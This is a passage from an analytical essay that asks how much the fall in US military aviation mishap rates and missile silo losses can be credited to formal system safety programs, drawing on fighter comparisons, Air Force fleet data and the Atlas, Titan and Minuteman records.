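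New designs probably flew less than 40 percent of the hours in 1984. A ten-year analysis in Air Force Safety (2003) lists mishap rates for the types in service from 1993 to 2002. They include the B-52 bomber, the C-130 and C-141 transports, the C-135 family of tankers and transports, and the T-37 and T-38 trainers, all ordered before September 1963. If these types were still flying in the 1990s, they and other old designs must have made up a large part of the fleet in 1984. Transports, tankers and trainers also tend to fly many hours.

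But the formula uses the share of mishaps, and fighters account for a larger share of mishaps than of flight hours. From 1993 to 2002 the F-16's mishap rate was 3.35, about 2.4 times the Air Force average of 1.38. Aircraft with that relative rate would have 40 percent of the mishaps if they flew only about 17 percent of the hours. So the assumed 40 percent is reasonable as a share of mishaps, even if it is too high as a share of hours.

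The speed of the improvement is harder to reconcile with turnover, because new aircraft arrive too gradually to cause such a fast drop by themselves. If new designs' share of mishaps had risen steadily from 10 to 40 percent over eight years, a 30 percent advantage would have lowered the fleet's rate by only about 1 percent a year. From 1979 to 1984, the rate fell by more than 9 percent a year.

### The Navy's later decline

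The Navy and Marine Corps made a larger share of their improvement after system safety arrived than the Air Force did. Their combined rate was almost 55 in 1954, 7.3 in 1975 and 2.2 in 1995. About 37 percent of the proportional decline from 1954 to 1995 came after 1975, while the aircraft on Banas's list were entering service. A supporter of system safety could reasonably prefer this series to the Air Force's.

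The Air Force had already made much the same improvement, though. Its rate fell from 7.3 at about the end of the 1950s to 2.2 in the early 1980s, a drop that took some 22 years, compared with 20 for the Navy and Marine Corps. For roughly the first half of that time, the Air Force had few or no aircraft designed under a system safety requirement. The naval services improved only slightly faster, although they had the requirement throughout their 20 years.

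This comparison is rough because the naval services fly from ships and could copy methods the Air Force had already tried. The higher damage threshold of 1982 also affected the two periods differently. Still, if the requirement had been the main cause of improvement, the naval rate should have fallen much faster than the Air Force rate had fallen from the same level.

### Operator mishaps fell first, then material failures

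Accident causes provide a second test. Hazard analysis during design should mainly prevent material-failure mishaps, such as an engine breaking up or a hydraulic line leaking onto hot metal, while better training should mainly prevent operator mishaps. If material-failure mishaps fell and operator mishaps did not, that would be evidence that better engineering helped, although engineering includes much more than system safety.

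Miholick studied 454 Air Force mishaps from 1979 to 1984, the years in which the plateau ended. Until 1982, operator mishaps led the decline. After that, the rate of material-failure mishaps, which Air Force analysts call "logistics" mishaps, fell 57 percent, from 1.22 to 0.53.

The second part of this pattern supports the case for system safety, while the first adds little. At about 3.3 million flying hours a year, the two rates correspond to a drop from roughly 40 mishaps a year to 18. If the underlying danger had not changed, a drop that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Miholick also ruled out the higher damage threshold as the cause.

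Fleet turnover cannot explain why material failures fell by more than half in so short a time, because new designs would have had to replace most of the fleet almost at once. Changes that reach old and new aircraft together, such as retrofits, better spare parts and better inspections, are a more plausible explanation. No single retrofit would have been enough. The F-111's stall inhibitor prevented about 1.2 losses a year, which lowered the Air Force's rate by less than 0.04. About 19 changes of that size would be needed to account for the fall of 0.69 in the material failure rate.

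System safety could have contributed to those changes, because the Air Force's specification had covered retrofits and other modifications since 1966. But engineers also redesigned parts after a series of failures under fly-fix-fly, and the fall in the rate doesn't show whether a hazard analysis or a crash prompted a redesign.

The cause figures still limit how much of the decline system safety can explain. If system safety caused the entire fall in material failures after 1982, the 1984 rate without it would have been about 2.46 instead of 1.77. That difference is about a tenth of the proportional decline since 1947, and less than 2 percent of the absolute decline. System safety could have contributed more only by preventing material failures before 1982 or by preventing crew mistakes.

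### Engine failures in the 1990s

The Air Force's later records show which material failures remained. Air Force Safety sorts the aircraft destroyed over ten years by the type of mishap:

| Type of mishap, fiscal 1993 to 2002 | Aircraft destroyed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 63 | 10 |
| Failure of another aircraft system | 22 | 8 |
| Flying into the ground, water or an obstacle | 59 | 132 |
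| Midair collision | 37 | 90 |
| Loss of control in flight | 31 | 22 |
| Taxi, takeoff and landing | 12 | 5 |
| Fuel problems | 10 | 10 |
| Bird and animal strikes | 7 | 24 |
| All mishaps, including other types | 243 | 310 |

Engine and system failures destroyed 85 aircraft, 35 percent of the total, but caused only 6 percent of the deaths. Fighter pilots usually have time to eject when an engine quits, but a pilot about to hit an unseen hillside does not know to eject. Preventing material failures therefore saves many more aircraft than lives, so measuring system safety by deaths alone would miss most of its potential benefit.

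Many of the engine failures happened in aircraft designed after MIL-STD-882. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the single-engine F-16 had the most engine failures of any Air Force aircraft in every year from 1993 to 1997. The Air Force responded with an extensive program to improve the engines. Engine failures destroyed 38 aircraft from 1993 to 1997 and 25 in the next five years.

So the requirement had not kept serious engine faults out of a new fighter, and the Air Force dealt with them largely by fixing engines already in service. Safety engineers may have removed other faults during design, and those would not appear in these figures. The F-16's crash record also partly reflects its single engine, because a failure that a twin-engine fighter could survive will often destroy an F-16.

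One or two faults can change the annual figures considerably. In fiscal 1999, engine failures destroyed nine aircraft, up from three the year before. Air Force Safety attributes the increase to seven similar fighter engine mishaps with two main causes. At the mid-1990s level of flying, seven mishaps add about 0.3 to the Air Force's rate, nearly a quarter of its ten-year average. It is therefore risky to read much into any short-term change in material failures, including the improvement after 1982. Fixing two bad faults can greatly reduce these failures without any general improvement in how a service designs aircraft.

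### The share of mishaps involving human error

By the mid-1990s, people's mistakes played a part in most serious accidents. GAO found that human error contributed to 73 percent of Class A flight mishaps across the services in fiscal 1994 and 1995. The shares were similar in each service:

| Service | Mishaps in which human error contributed, fiscal 1994 and 1995 |
|---|---|
| Air Force | 71% |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 74% |
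| Army | 76% |

The Naval Safety Center put the share of Navy and Marine Corps mishaps involving human error at 80 percent for 1990 to 1994. The two services had only a few dozen mishaps a year, so the difference from GAO's 74 percent may be chance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force attributed two-thirds of its 2002 accidents primarily to human factors. That measure is narrower than GAO's, which included any mishap where human error contributed at all, so the lower number does not show that crews had improved.

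By GAO's figures, the Air Force's mishap rate in 1995 was 1.5. If human error contributed to 71 percent of its mishaps, the rest amounted to a rate of about 0.4. Purely mechanical improvements that prevented all of those would have lowered the overall rate only to about 1.1.

However, a high human-error share doesn't show that engineering failed, because successful engineering would leave a high share too. Suppose a service starts with a mishap rate of 4, half from material failures and half from human error. If material failures fall to 0.5 and human errors to 1.5, the human-error share rises from 50 to 75 percent even though crews are making fewer fatal mistakes. The share describes only the accidents that remain, but judging what system safety achieved depends mostly on the accidents that stopped happening.

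### Why the labels are unreliable

The Air Force's definition of a "logistics" mishap includes faults in design, manufacture, overhaul, repair, maintenance and servicing. If a mishap happens because a mechanic left a bolt loose, it counts as a logistics mishap, although the error is human and a system safety program might have had nothing to do with it. Better maintenance could therefore explain part of the fall in material failures after 1982.

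The "operations" category is just as broad and can include mishaps involving air traffic control, training, supervision or written guidance, as well as the crew's own flying. Accidents that fit neither group, such as bird strikes, go into a miscellaneous group, as do accidents that investigators lack the information to explain.

Assigning each accident one main cause also hides how causes combine. In February 2003 an Air Force MH-53M helicopter suffered more than $15 million in damage while landing at a training range in Kuwait. The crew had not studied the landing site well enough to know whether the helicopter could land there safely. The investigation board blamed both the crew's preparation and a deficiency in the aircraft's design. Either better planning or a more tolerant design might have prevented the damage, but a system that allows only one primary cause would classify the accident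 under just one of them.

A mishap's type can be mistaken for its cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine says human error destroyed 127 Air Force aircraft and killed 244 people from 1993 to 2002. Those numbers exactly match the combined totals in Air Force Safety for flying into the ground, midair collisions and losses of control. But Air Force Safety warns that these types are not causes. A faulty part might make an aircraft go out of control, for example, so the true number of losses to human error could be higher or lower than 127.

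Good design can also prevent mistakes or make them harmless. Banas says the purpose of a safety program includes finding sound equipment that people are likely to operate improperly, as well as defective equipment. A control that a tired pilot cannot confuse with the one beside it would reduce operator mishaps, but people would probably credit training rather than the design.

Flying into the ground is the best example of how the boundary between human error and engineering problems moves. It killed more people than any other type of mishap in the ten years to 2002 and destroyed an average of six aircraft a year. Major General Kenneth Hess, then the Air Force's safety chief, called it an ever-present danger of combat flying and said that what remained was to concentrate on people's errors. About a decade later the Air Force also turned to engineering, with the F-16's automatic ground collision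 avoidance system.

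## Aircraft designed with and without a system safety program

The best-known comparison of aircraft with and without a system safety program is between two Navy fighters, the F-14 Tomcat, whose airframe had a formal program, and the F-4 Phantom, which never had one. The Air Force Safety Agency reports that through 1981 the F-14 had 5.77 material-failure accidents per 100,000 flying hours, 39 percent below the F-4's rate of 9.52.

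### The F-4 and the F-14

This comparison is a more direct test than the fleet-wide mishap rate, because both fighters flew somewhat similar missions for the same service and a count of material failures leaves out most crashes that pilots caused. But the agency warns that the figures do not "prove" the merit of a system safety program. It lists four other differences that probably contributed: the state of the art, the operating environment, the design environment, and the contractor.

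Engineers started work on the F-4 in the early 1950s and on the F-14 in the late 1960s. Manufacturers learned a great deal about jets in between, and much of that would have gone into the F-14 even without a safety engineer. McDonnell built the F-4 and Grumman built the F-14, and one company may also have been better at making reliable carrier aircraft.

The F-4 also flew through most of the Vietnam War, while the F-14 reached the fleet as the war was ending. Heavy wartime flying wears out aircraft and leaves less time to maintain them, so it could raise the rate of material failures as well as pilot error.

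The F-4's Air Force record suggests that accident rates depend heavily on the operator. StrategyPage reports under 5 accidents per 100,000 hours for the Air Force F-4, apparently from all causes. That is about half the Navy F-4's rate from material failures alone, although the basic design was the same and neither service's F-4 had a safety program. The two services may not have counted the same accidents. If their counts are even roughly comparable, the accident rate depended more on who flew the F-4, and from where, than on whether the Navy flew the F-4 or the F-14.

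The agency's rates are also averages over each fighter's whole career up to 1981. The F-4's average includes the early 1960s, when all naval flying was much more dangerous, so the F-14 looks better by comparison. But the F-14's average gives more weight to its troublesome first years, and it includes engine failures, which a program for the airframe could do little about. Without the yearly figures, it is hard to say which distortion is larger.

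Even if system safety programs caused the whole gap, they would explain only a small part of the long decline in the Navy's mishap rate. The agency attributes about a third of Air Force mishaps in the late 1980s to logistics factors and says that only some of those were really design problems. If the Navy's share was similar, 33 of every 100 mishaps would be material failures. If every aircraft also gained as much from system safety as the F-14 supposedly did, there would have been about 54 material failures without the programs (33 ÷ 0.61), and 121 mishaps in all. The programs would then have lowered the overall rate by about 17 percent.

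The naval mishap rate fell by 96 percent between 1954 and 1995. A 17 percent reduction is about 6 percent of that decline on the proportional scale. The true figure could be higher if safety engineers also prevented pilot errors, or if later programs achieved more than the F-14's did.

### Four fighters over their first 100,000 hours

Jones compares fighters more fairly by counting each one's mishaps during its first 100,000 flying hours. New aircraft usually crash more often than mature ones because they still have hidden flaws. Her chart adds the F-8 Crusader, an older Navy fighter, and the newer F-18. She describes the F-14's safety program as "modest" and the F-18's as more extensive.

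| Fighter | System safety program | Mishaps in first 100,000 hours | Fall from previous fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-8 | None | 129 | |
| F-4 | None | about 50 | 61% |
| F-14 | Modest | 18 | 64% |
| F-18 | Extensive | 7 | 61% |

Jones presents the F-18 as a good example of what an "aggressive" system safety effort can do for the Navy, but the three declines in mishaps are almost the same size. The F-4 had 61 percent fewer mishaps than the F-8, and neither had a program. If the programs were the main reason that later fighters had fewer mishaps, the last two declines should be larger than the first.

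The dates strengthen this objection. The F-4 reached the fleet only about four years after the F-8, the F-14 roughly twelve years after the F-4, and the F-18 about ten years after the F-14. The fastest improvement therefore came before the Navy required any system safety work. The F-4's second engine and second crew member could explain that improvement, as could its arrival just as the Navy was opening its replacement air groups.

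Accident rates for Air Force fighters fell quickly in the same period. StrategyPage gives a rate of 383 accidents per 100,000 hours for the F-89 in the early 1950s, and rates in the 20s for a new generation of aircraft a decade later.

Supporters can reply that the easiest hazards disappear first, so each further fall of 60 percent is harder to achieve than the last. On this view, improvements in fighter safety would have slowed in the 1970s without system safety. The chart cannot rule this out, because it includes only four aircraft and all the later ones had a program.

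The argument against Jones also depends on the F-4's number, which is hard to read in the scanned thesis. If it were 75 instead of 50, the first fall would be 42 percent and the second 76 percent, and the chart would support system safety much more strongly.

The F-14 had 64 percent fewer mishaps of all kinds than the F-4 in its first 100,000 hours, but its rate of material failures through 1981 was only 39 percent lower. Hazard analysis should do most to prevent material failures, so the F-14's advantage should have been greatest there. The comparisons cover different periods of each fighter's career, so they only weakly suggest that better training or easier handling accounted for much of the difference in mishaps.

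### The F-18's lead over the F-14

Jones also gives exact rates for the two newest fighters, 7.07 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours for the F-18 and 18.42 for the F-14 at the same point in its career. These rates correspond to seven and 18 mishaps, each in a little under 100,000 hours.

Luck can matter a great deal with counts this small. If mishaps happen independently, the 95 percent interval for the underlying rate is about 2.8 to 14.4 for the F-18 and 10.7 to 28.4 for the F-14. These intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real. A better test compares the two counts directly. If the fighters were equally dangerous, each of the 25 mishaps would be as likely to involve one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur about 4 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but this test does not identify the cause.

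The result is also sensitive to a change in which mishaps were counted. The damage threshold rose in 1982, after the F-14's first 100,000 hours but before most of the F-18's. If three of the F-14's 18 mishaps would not have counted under the new threshold, the split would be 15 to 7, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time. Three is plausible, since about a quarter of naval Class A mishaps in 1975 did not destroy an aircraft.

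Naval flying was also becoming safer overall. GAO's combined rate for the Navy and Marine Corps was 7.3 in 1975 and 2.2 in 1995, which implies about 4.0 in 1985 if the decline was steady. The F-14's early rate was about 2.5 times the naval average of its time, and the F-18's was about 1.8 times the average a decade later. Relative to these averages, the F-18's early rate was about 30 percent lower than the F-14's, compared with about 60 percent lower before the adjustment. Twenty-five mishaps are too few to distinguish a 30 percent difference from chance.

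Jones notes that the Navy was losing F-18s at a much lower rate than it had planned. But the F-14's initial mishap rate was also well below expectations, even though its system safety program was modest. When mishap rates are falling, forecasts based on older aircraft will overestimate the losses of almost any new one.

Jones values the F-18's program by assuming only that it saved one aircraft, worth $22.8 million. That would account for one mishap of the 11-mishap difference between the two fighters.

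Jones says the Navy was spending less money and assigning fewer people to system safety on the aircraft that followed the F-18. If the F-18's extensive program caused its low mishap rate, those later aircraft should have had higher rates than the trend in naval flying would predict. Comparing them with the F-18 at equal flying hours, and including the cost of each safety program, would be a more informative test than another comparison with the F-4, because every aircraft compared would have had some kind of program and a fairly modern design.

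### The F-14's coolant fires

The F-14's safety program does seem to have failed in one case, a radar coolant leak that started fires in flight and cost the Navy $12.8 million. The failed part was an elapsed-time indicator, a small gauge that records how long equipment has been running.

A hazard analysis could reasonably have caught this. An engineer only had to notice that the coolant was flammable, that a part could leak, and that something nearby was hot enough to ignite the coolant. The F-14's program found 133 serious hazards, including the badly placed fuel vent, but missed this one.

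But the fires explain little of the F-14's gap with the F-18. The confirmed damage was less than the $17.8 million the Navy had originally paid for one F-14. Investigators suspected the same leak in two unexplained losses, which would bring the total to perhaps three aircraft. It isn't clear how many of those mishaps happened in the first 100,000 hours, but even if all three did, removing them would leave the F-14 with 15 mishaps, more than twice the F-18's seven.

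Engines may have mattered more. Jones says that engine problems and fires together caused a significant number of the F-14's mishaps. The F-18 used a different type of engine, and the engines were not chosen through the airframe's safety program. Some of the F-18's safety advantage is therefore probably due to a better engine.

### Old and new designs in the Air Force

A wider comparison is possible for the Air Force because in the 1990s it still flew many aircraft that predated its September 1963 system safety requirement. Air Force Safety (2003) gives Class A flight mishap rates by aircraft type for fiscal 1993 to 2002. The table groups some of these rates by aircraft role.

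| Role | Designs begun before the requirement | Later designs |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | B-52: 0.72 | B-1: 1.54 |
| Transports | C-141: 0.27; C-130: 0.42 | C-5: 0.45; C-17: 1.22 |
| Tankers | C-135: 0.09 | KC-10: 0.76 |
| Trainers | T-37: 0.35; T-38: 0.45 | T-1: 0.00 |
| Helicopters | H-1: 2.84; H-53: 6.49 | H-60: 3.46 |
| Fighters and attack aircraft | None listed | A-10: 1.94; F-15: 2.04; F-16: 3.35; F-117: 4.62 |

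Among bombers, transports and tankers, the older designs had lower rates. But by the 1990s the Air Force had been finding and fixing faults in the B-52 and the C-130 for about forty years, while the C-17 was in its first decade of service. The lower rates therefore aren't evidence that system safety made aircraft more dangerous. There is no simple way to correct for the difference in age, because the relationship between aircraft age and mishaps is unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service.

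Repair costs also raise the mishap rates of newer aircraft. *Secret Drone Crash, B-1 Engine Malfunction Among Major 2019 Air Force Mishaps* (2020) reports that the Air Force's Class A aviation rate finished 2019 slightly above its ten-year average, although the year tied for the fewest aviation deaths in the service's history and had the second-fewest destroyed aircraft. The Air Force attributed the higher rate to the cost of damage from loose objects and the cost of advanced technology in newer airframes. Comparing rates of destroyed aircraft would therefore be fairer.

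### The B-52 and the B-1

The B-52 first flew in 1952, a decade before the first system safety requirement. The B-1B had an unusually large system safety staff, yet the B-1's mishap rate was about twice the B-52's in the ten years to 2002. In 2009, StrategyPage gave rates of 3.48 for the B-1 and less than 1.5 for the B-52, probably over each bomber's whole career.

The gap between the B-1 and B-52 rates over ten years could easily be due to chance. Air Force Safety mentions at least four costly B-1 mishaps in that period. If those were the only ones, a rate of 1.54 per 100,000 flying hours implies about 260,000 hours flown. At the B-52's rate of 0.72, the same number of hours would have produced about two mishaps. The longer record makes chance a less likely explanation, though StrategyPage does not give the number of accidents behind its rates.

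The bombers' missions explain the difference in their mishap rates better than their safety programs do. The Air Force designed the B-1 to fly low and fast, with wings that sweep back for high speed. StrategyPage calls the B-52 a "flying truck" by comparison. At least two of the four B-1 mishaps involved flying into the ground or an obstacle, another was a loss of control, and only one was a failure of an aircraft system. A crew flying close to the ground has little time to recover from a mistake, and a review of the hydraulic drawings would not have given it more time.

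Aircraft with different missions can have very different mishap rates even when none of them was designed under a system safety program. The U-2 spy plane and the C-135 family, which consists mainly of large tankers and transports, both date from the mid-1950s, long before such programs. The U-2 flies extremely high and is notoriously hard to land. Its rate from 1993 to 2002 was 6.51, more than 70 times the C-135's rate of 0.09. The F-14's early rate was only 2.6 times the F-18's, so even a modest difference in how two aircraft fly could hide the effect of a safety program or create the appearance of one.

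### Helicopters and fighters

Helicopters give another comparison between old and new designs. The H-1 "Huey" and the H-60 Black Hawk both began as Army helicopters, the H-1 in the 1950s and the H-60 after MIL-STD-882 was issued. In Air Force service, the H-60 had a higher mishap rate than the H-1, 3.46 against 2.84. But the Air Force used many of its H-60s for combat rescue, often at night and close to the ground, and gave its H-1s easier work such as carrying people around missile bases. The Army flew both types in much larger numbers and on more similar missions, so its records would provide a better test.

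The H-53 was one of the most dangerous aircraft in the Air Force, with a mishap rate of 6.49, nearly as high as the U-2's. The Air Force's H-53s included the PAVE LOW helicopters, on which a safety engineer had found the radar fault that could send the aircraft down to zero altitude. Supporters of system safety can fairly count that as one of their clearest successes. But PAVE LOW crews flew low in the dark and in bad weather, and removing one deadly hazard did not give the H-53 a low mishap rate.

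Comparing the fighters is harder because the Air Force's list includes none from before the requirement. StrategyPage's figure of under 5 for the F-4 is higher than the rates for the F-15 (2.04) and the F-16 (3.35), which is consistent with newer designs being safer. But the F-4 figure probably includes data from the 1960s, when the Air Force's overall rate was higher, while the other two come from the 1990s, when both fighters were already mature.

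The F-22, a stealth fighter designed long after the F-15, shows no obvious further improvement in safety. StrategyPage wrote in 2009 that the F-22 would eventually have 2 to 3 accidents per 100,000 hours, about the same as the F-15 or slightly worse. That was a forecast, and the F-22's high repair costs could raise its Class A rate even if it rarely crashed.

The F-15 and F-16 are a more useful comparison because the Air Force ordered both after it began requiring system safety work and flew both throughout the same ten years. The F-16's rate was still 1.64 times the F-15's, at least partly because the F-16 has only one engine. The F-4's rate of material failures was 1.65 times the F-14's. Two fighters subject to the requirement can therefore differ about as much as the F-4 and F-14, the pair that supporters cite as evidence for it.

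## What the missile record can and cannot show

The system safety requirement began with ballistic missiles, and their accidents fell sharply, but comparing Atlas F with Minuteman cannot separate the effect of system safety from that of a change in fuel. Explosions destroyed four of the Air Force's 72 Atlas F silos in little more than two years of service, and all four involved liquid propellants. Minuteman, the first missile with a contractual system safety program, uses solid fuel and has spent decades in hundreds of silos with no such explosion on the public record.

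### Checking the story of the early losses

The usual account of how system safety began comes from the Air Force itself. According to Jones, the Air Force lost five silos and at least five people in the early 1960s while testing its first missiles and activating their sites, and very few launches succeeded. Investigators traced many of the failures to design, planning and management decisions. The first system safety requirement followed in April 1962.

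The dates do not fit this story well. *LOX and RP-1* (Simpson 2006), an article for Air Force missile veterans, describes the four Atlas F explosions, drawing largely on 1964 Senate hearings.

| Date | Base | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 1963 | Walker, New Mexico | Contaminated liquid oxygen, or broken bolts in an oxygen filter |
| February 13, 1964 | Walker | Leaked fuel caught fire after an order to cut power stopped the cooling of a diesel engine |
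| March 9, 1964 | Walker | The crew kept a valve shut, pressure forced it open, and the escaping oxygen broke the cables holding the missile |
| May 14, 1964 | Altus, Oklahoma | A misaligned pipe connection leaked oxygen, and the fire spray failed |

All four explosions happened between 14 and 25 months after April 1962, so they cannot have prompted the requirement. The fifth silo was probably a Titan I test silo at Vandenberg in California, where an elevator's brakes failed while it was lowering a fueled missile. The count is uncertain, though, because AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *Site Accidents At Operational Bases* lists three more accidents during Atlas test launches at Vandenberg.

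*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) quotes a 1984 Air Force handbook that describes what appears to be the same Titan accident. The designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for lifting a fueled missile to the surface. They had not considered that the missile would have to go back down with its fuel on board when a test ended without a launch. A system safety engineer would be expected to ask about that kind of case.

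The handbook also attributes the five deaths to a single failure in a hydraulic system, which dropped a 120-ton door. Simpson says that none of the serious accidents after the Air Force began operating Atlas and Titan killed or injured anyone, but that people had died during construction. The five deaths were therefore probably unrelated to the explosions.

None of these accounts gives a figure for the "extremely low" launch success rate. The handbook attributes launch failures to gyroscopes and electrical plugs installed backwards, to skipped steps, and to managers who pressed ahead to meet the schedule. One Atlas site at Walker failed seven practice countdowns in a row and blew up on the eighth.

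The early losses are still useful evidence. The Air Force designed the Atlas F before system safety programs were required, so the missile's explosions show what could happen without a formal program.

### Losses per silo-year

Dividing the number of silos lost by silo-years gives a rough loss rate, where one silo-year is one silo in service for one year. *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists when the missiles entered service and came off alert. For example, the 72 Atlas F silos averaged about 2.2 years each, or about 160 silo-years in total. The table counts a silo as lost if an accident destroyed it or ended its service.

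| Missile | Propellant | Silos | Silo-years | Silos lost in service | Losses per 1,000 silo-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas F | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 72 | about 160 | 4 | 25 |
| Titan I | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 54 | about 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Titan II | Storable liquids | 54 | about 1,100 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Minuteman, to September 1991 | Solid | 1,000 at the peak | about 26,000 | None recorded | 0 |

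The Minuteman figure assumes a steady build-up from October 1962 to 1,000 missiles in April 1967. The table leaves out the losses at Vandenberg's test sites and 57 older Atlas missiles, which the Air Force did not keep upright in silos.

Atlas F and Titan I used the same propellants, and the Air Force designed both before the system safety requirement. All four losses were on Atlas F. If both missiles had the same underlying risk, that would happen about 8 percent of the time, so Titan I may have been safer, or the difference may be due to chance.

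Minuteman's advantage is far too large to be luck. At Titan II's rate, it would have lost about 47 silos by 1991. Its count of zero losses is less certain than the other counts because Norris and Cochran were listing forces, not accidents. But they do note both Titan II losses, and a Minuteman silo explosion would have been hard to keep out of the histories. Minuteman has also added more than 10,000 silo-years since 1991. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Snapshot of the Strategic Missile and Bomber Force* counted 447 Minuteman IIIs in silos in September 2014.

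Counting deaths gives a different ranking. Titan II's worst accident was a fire, not a silo explosion. It killed 53 workers at a complex near Searcy, Arkansas, on August 9, 1965, according to Christ's *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*. US Deadly Events' *Titan II ICBM silo fire leading to workmen suffocation* quotes the National Fire Protection Association as saying that a cutting torch accidentally severed a hydraulic line. The fire used up the oxygen and filled the silo with smoke. The Atlas F explosions killed no one.

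### What solid fuel removed

An Atlas F could hold its kerosene fuel for long periods, but its liquid oxygen, at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit, boiled away, so crews had to pump it in just before launch. To practice, they loaded 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen into a missile that already held 12,000 gallons of fuel. They raised the missile to the surface, simulated a launch, lowered it and drained the oxygen. All four explosions happened during these exercises.

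The number of exercises is thus a better measure of exposure than silo-years. Later in 1963 the Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, began requiring an exercise at least every 90 days. If each Atlas F had averaged four a year throughout its service, the Air Force would have run about 640 exercises and lost one silo per 160. Minuteman crews ran none, because their missiles came from the manufacturer already loaded with solid propellant. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force today, calls liquid fuel the Atlas's largest shortcoming.

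Titan II falls between the two. According to the Titan Missile Museum's *Titan II History*, its propellants could stay on board indefinitely, so crews did not have to load them before a launch. But the propellants ignited on contact with each other, which made any leak dangerous. In January 1978, a leak near Damascus, Arkansas, sent a toxic cloud 3,000 feet long across a highway. In September 1980, the missile at the same complex exploded, killing an airman and destroying the site, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*.

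The requirement only partly covered Titan II. The Air Force Safety Agency says the 1962 exhibit applied from initial design through installation and checkout. Titan II began entering service in June 1963, so engineers must have done most of its design before then, and its 24 years of operation fell outside the exhibit. Even if the work at Searcy counted as a modification, no system safety specification covered it, because the Air Force did not add modernization and retrofit until ten months after the fire.

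Titan II's rate of silo losses was about 93 percent lower than Atlas F's. The change of propellant and the end of routine propellant loading can explain much of the difference without hazard analysis. Titan II crews and maintainers also had many more years to learn.

### When a process deserves credit for a technology

The choice of solid fuel is hard to credit to system safety, even though removing a hazard by design is the remedy the process prefers. Atomic Archive's *LGM-30 Minuteman III ICBM* dates the idea for Minuteman to the late 1950s, several years before the system safety requirement, and emphasizes the missile's quick reaction compared with slower liquid-fueled missiles. A missile that needs no fueling can launch sooner, so the Air Force had a strong military reason to want solid fuel even if liquid fuel had been perfectly safe.

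Leveson writes that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions affecting safety in a project's earliest phases. By that measure, engineers had made most of those decisions for the first Minuteman by April 1962. The program's director made system safety a contract deliverable only that fall, and the first missile went on alert in October. Saying that the first Minuteman was "built under" the requirement therefore overstates how much the requirement could have shaped its design.

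A hazard-analysis process can be credited for the use of a technology if the analysis came before the decision to use it and changed that decision. Suppose a project's managers favored liquid fuel because it was cheaper, but a safety engineer's comparison of propellant fires persuaded them to switch to solid fuel. The process would deserve much of the credit for preventing fires. If the managers would have chosen solid fuel anyway for its speed, the comparison would have prevented no fires, even if it was accurate.

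Choosing solid fuel eliminated a whole group of accidents at once, including ones nobody had thought of, whereas hazard analysts usually start with a design someone has already chosen and look for its faults one at a time. Their work matters most for dangers that the new technology leaves in place or creates.

Some also claim that the accidents themselves brought about the change. Leveson says that fixing the early missiles' faults would have cost so much that the Air Force retired them and sped up Minuteman. Simpson reports more cautiously that some people at the time thought the explosions contributed to the early retirement of the Atlas F. If the explosions did contribute, part of the credit belongs to fly-fix-fly.

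### The accident Minuteman's engineers were trying to prevent

Minuteman's speed and automation created a different danger, a launch that nobody had ordered. Preventing one was the main concern of the missile's safety work, which began before it was formally required. A committee under James Fletcher reviewed the missile for the Air Force in the summer of 1961. The Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) recommends a separate system to keep every missile disabled until an order arrived to enable it. The committee also wanted constant monitoring of the mechanical decoder wheel, a critical part of the launch controls. It asked for an analysis of how a silo fire could affect the warhead and a continuing study of how the system could fail.

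The committee thought all the safety features it suggested could have gone into the design two or three years earlier. That supports the case for early hazard analysis. It also shows that a one-time expert review could find important hazards without a standing requirement.

Bell Telephone Laboratories then studied the launch controls and in September 1962 introduced the fault tree. To build one, an engineer starts with an unwanted event, such as an accidental launch, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The probabilities roughly add if any one of several failures would be enough, and multiply if several independent failures must happen together. Banas says the Air Force's safety requirements for Minuteman prompted this technique, although the Fletcher committee had already called for much the same analysis.

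Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* shows that fault tree analysis had become a contract task for a later version of the system. The contractors had to calculate the probability of accidental and faulty launches, find the failures that contributed too much to it, and recommend corrections. The plan assumes that a fault lasts 48 hours if normal maintenance would detect and repair it, and until the next scheduled maintenance if it would go undetected.

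That rule makes a large difference. Suppose a part fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If maintainers fix each failure within 48 hours, the part has about a 0.5 percent chance of being broken at any moment. If a failure can stay hidden for a year, the part has a 58 percent chance of having failed by the end of the year. When an accidental launch needs two such faults at once, monitoring lowers the chance of both from about 1 in 3 to about 1 in 43,000. The committee's request to monitor the decoder wheel was therefore sensible.

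A comparison with the older missiles cannot show any of this. Neither Simpson nor Norris and Cochran mention an accidental launch of an Atlas, a Titan or a Minuteman. If there were none, the record cannot show whether the safety program was very effective or did nothing, because Minuteman could not have had fewer accidental launches than the older missiles.

### Why there is no missile mishap rate

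No published series of missile mishap rates is comparable to the aircraft rate, which is calculated per flying hour. A missile may sit idle in its silo for years, so a missile rate needs a different denominator. Silo-years, launches and propellant loadings are all possible, but they measure different risks. A rate per silo-year would suggest that the Atlas F's risk depended on time in the silo, although it came mostly from propellant-loading exercises. A rate per launch would include gyroscope and plug errors but exclude every silo fire.

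The services' guided-missile mishap category would not solve this problem. It covers everything from small air-to-air missiles to intercontinental ones, along with launch equipment, so a rise in the count could come from a new kind of fighter armament. The damage threshold for Class A mishaps has also risen, so a leak that counted in one year might not have counted in a later one.

Lists of nuclear weapon accidents are not a reliable substitute for missile mishap rates. Atlas crews removed the warhead before loading both propellants, so the lists would omit the four Atlas explosions. They would include the Titan II explosion at Damascus because that missile carried its warhead. This would make the Titan II look more dangerous than the Atlas F, although it lost silos at less than a tenth of the rate.

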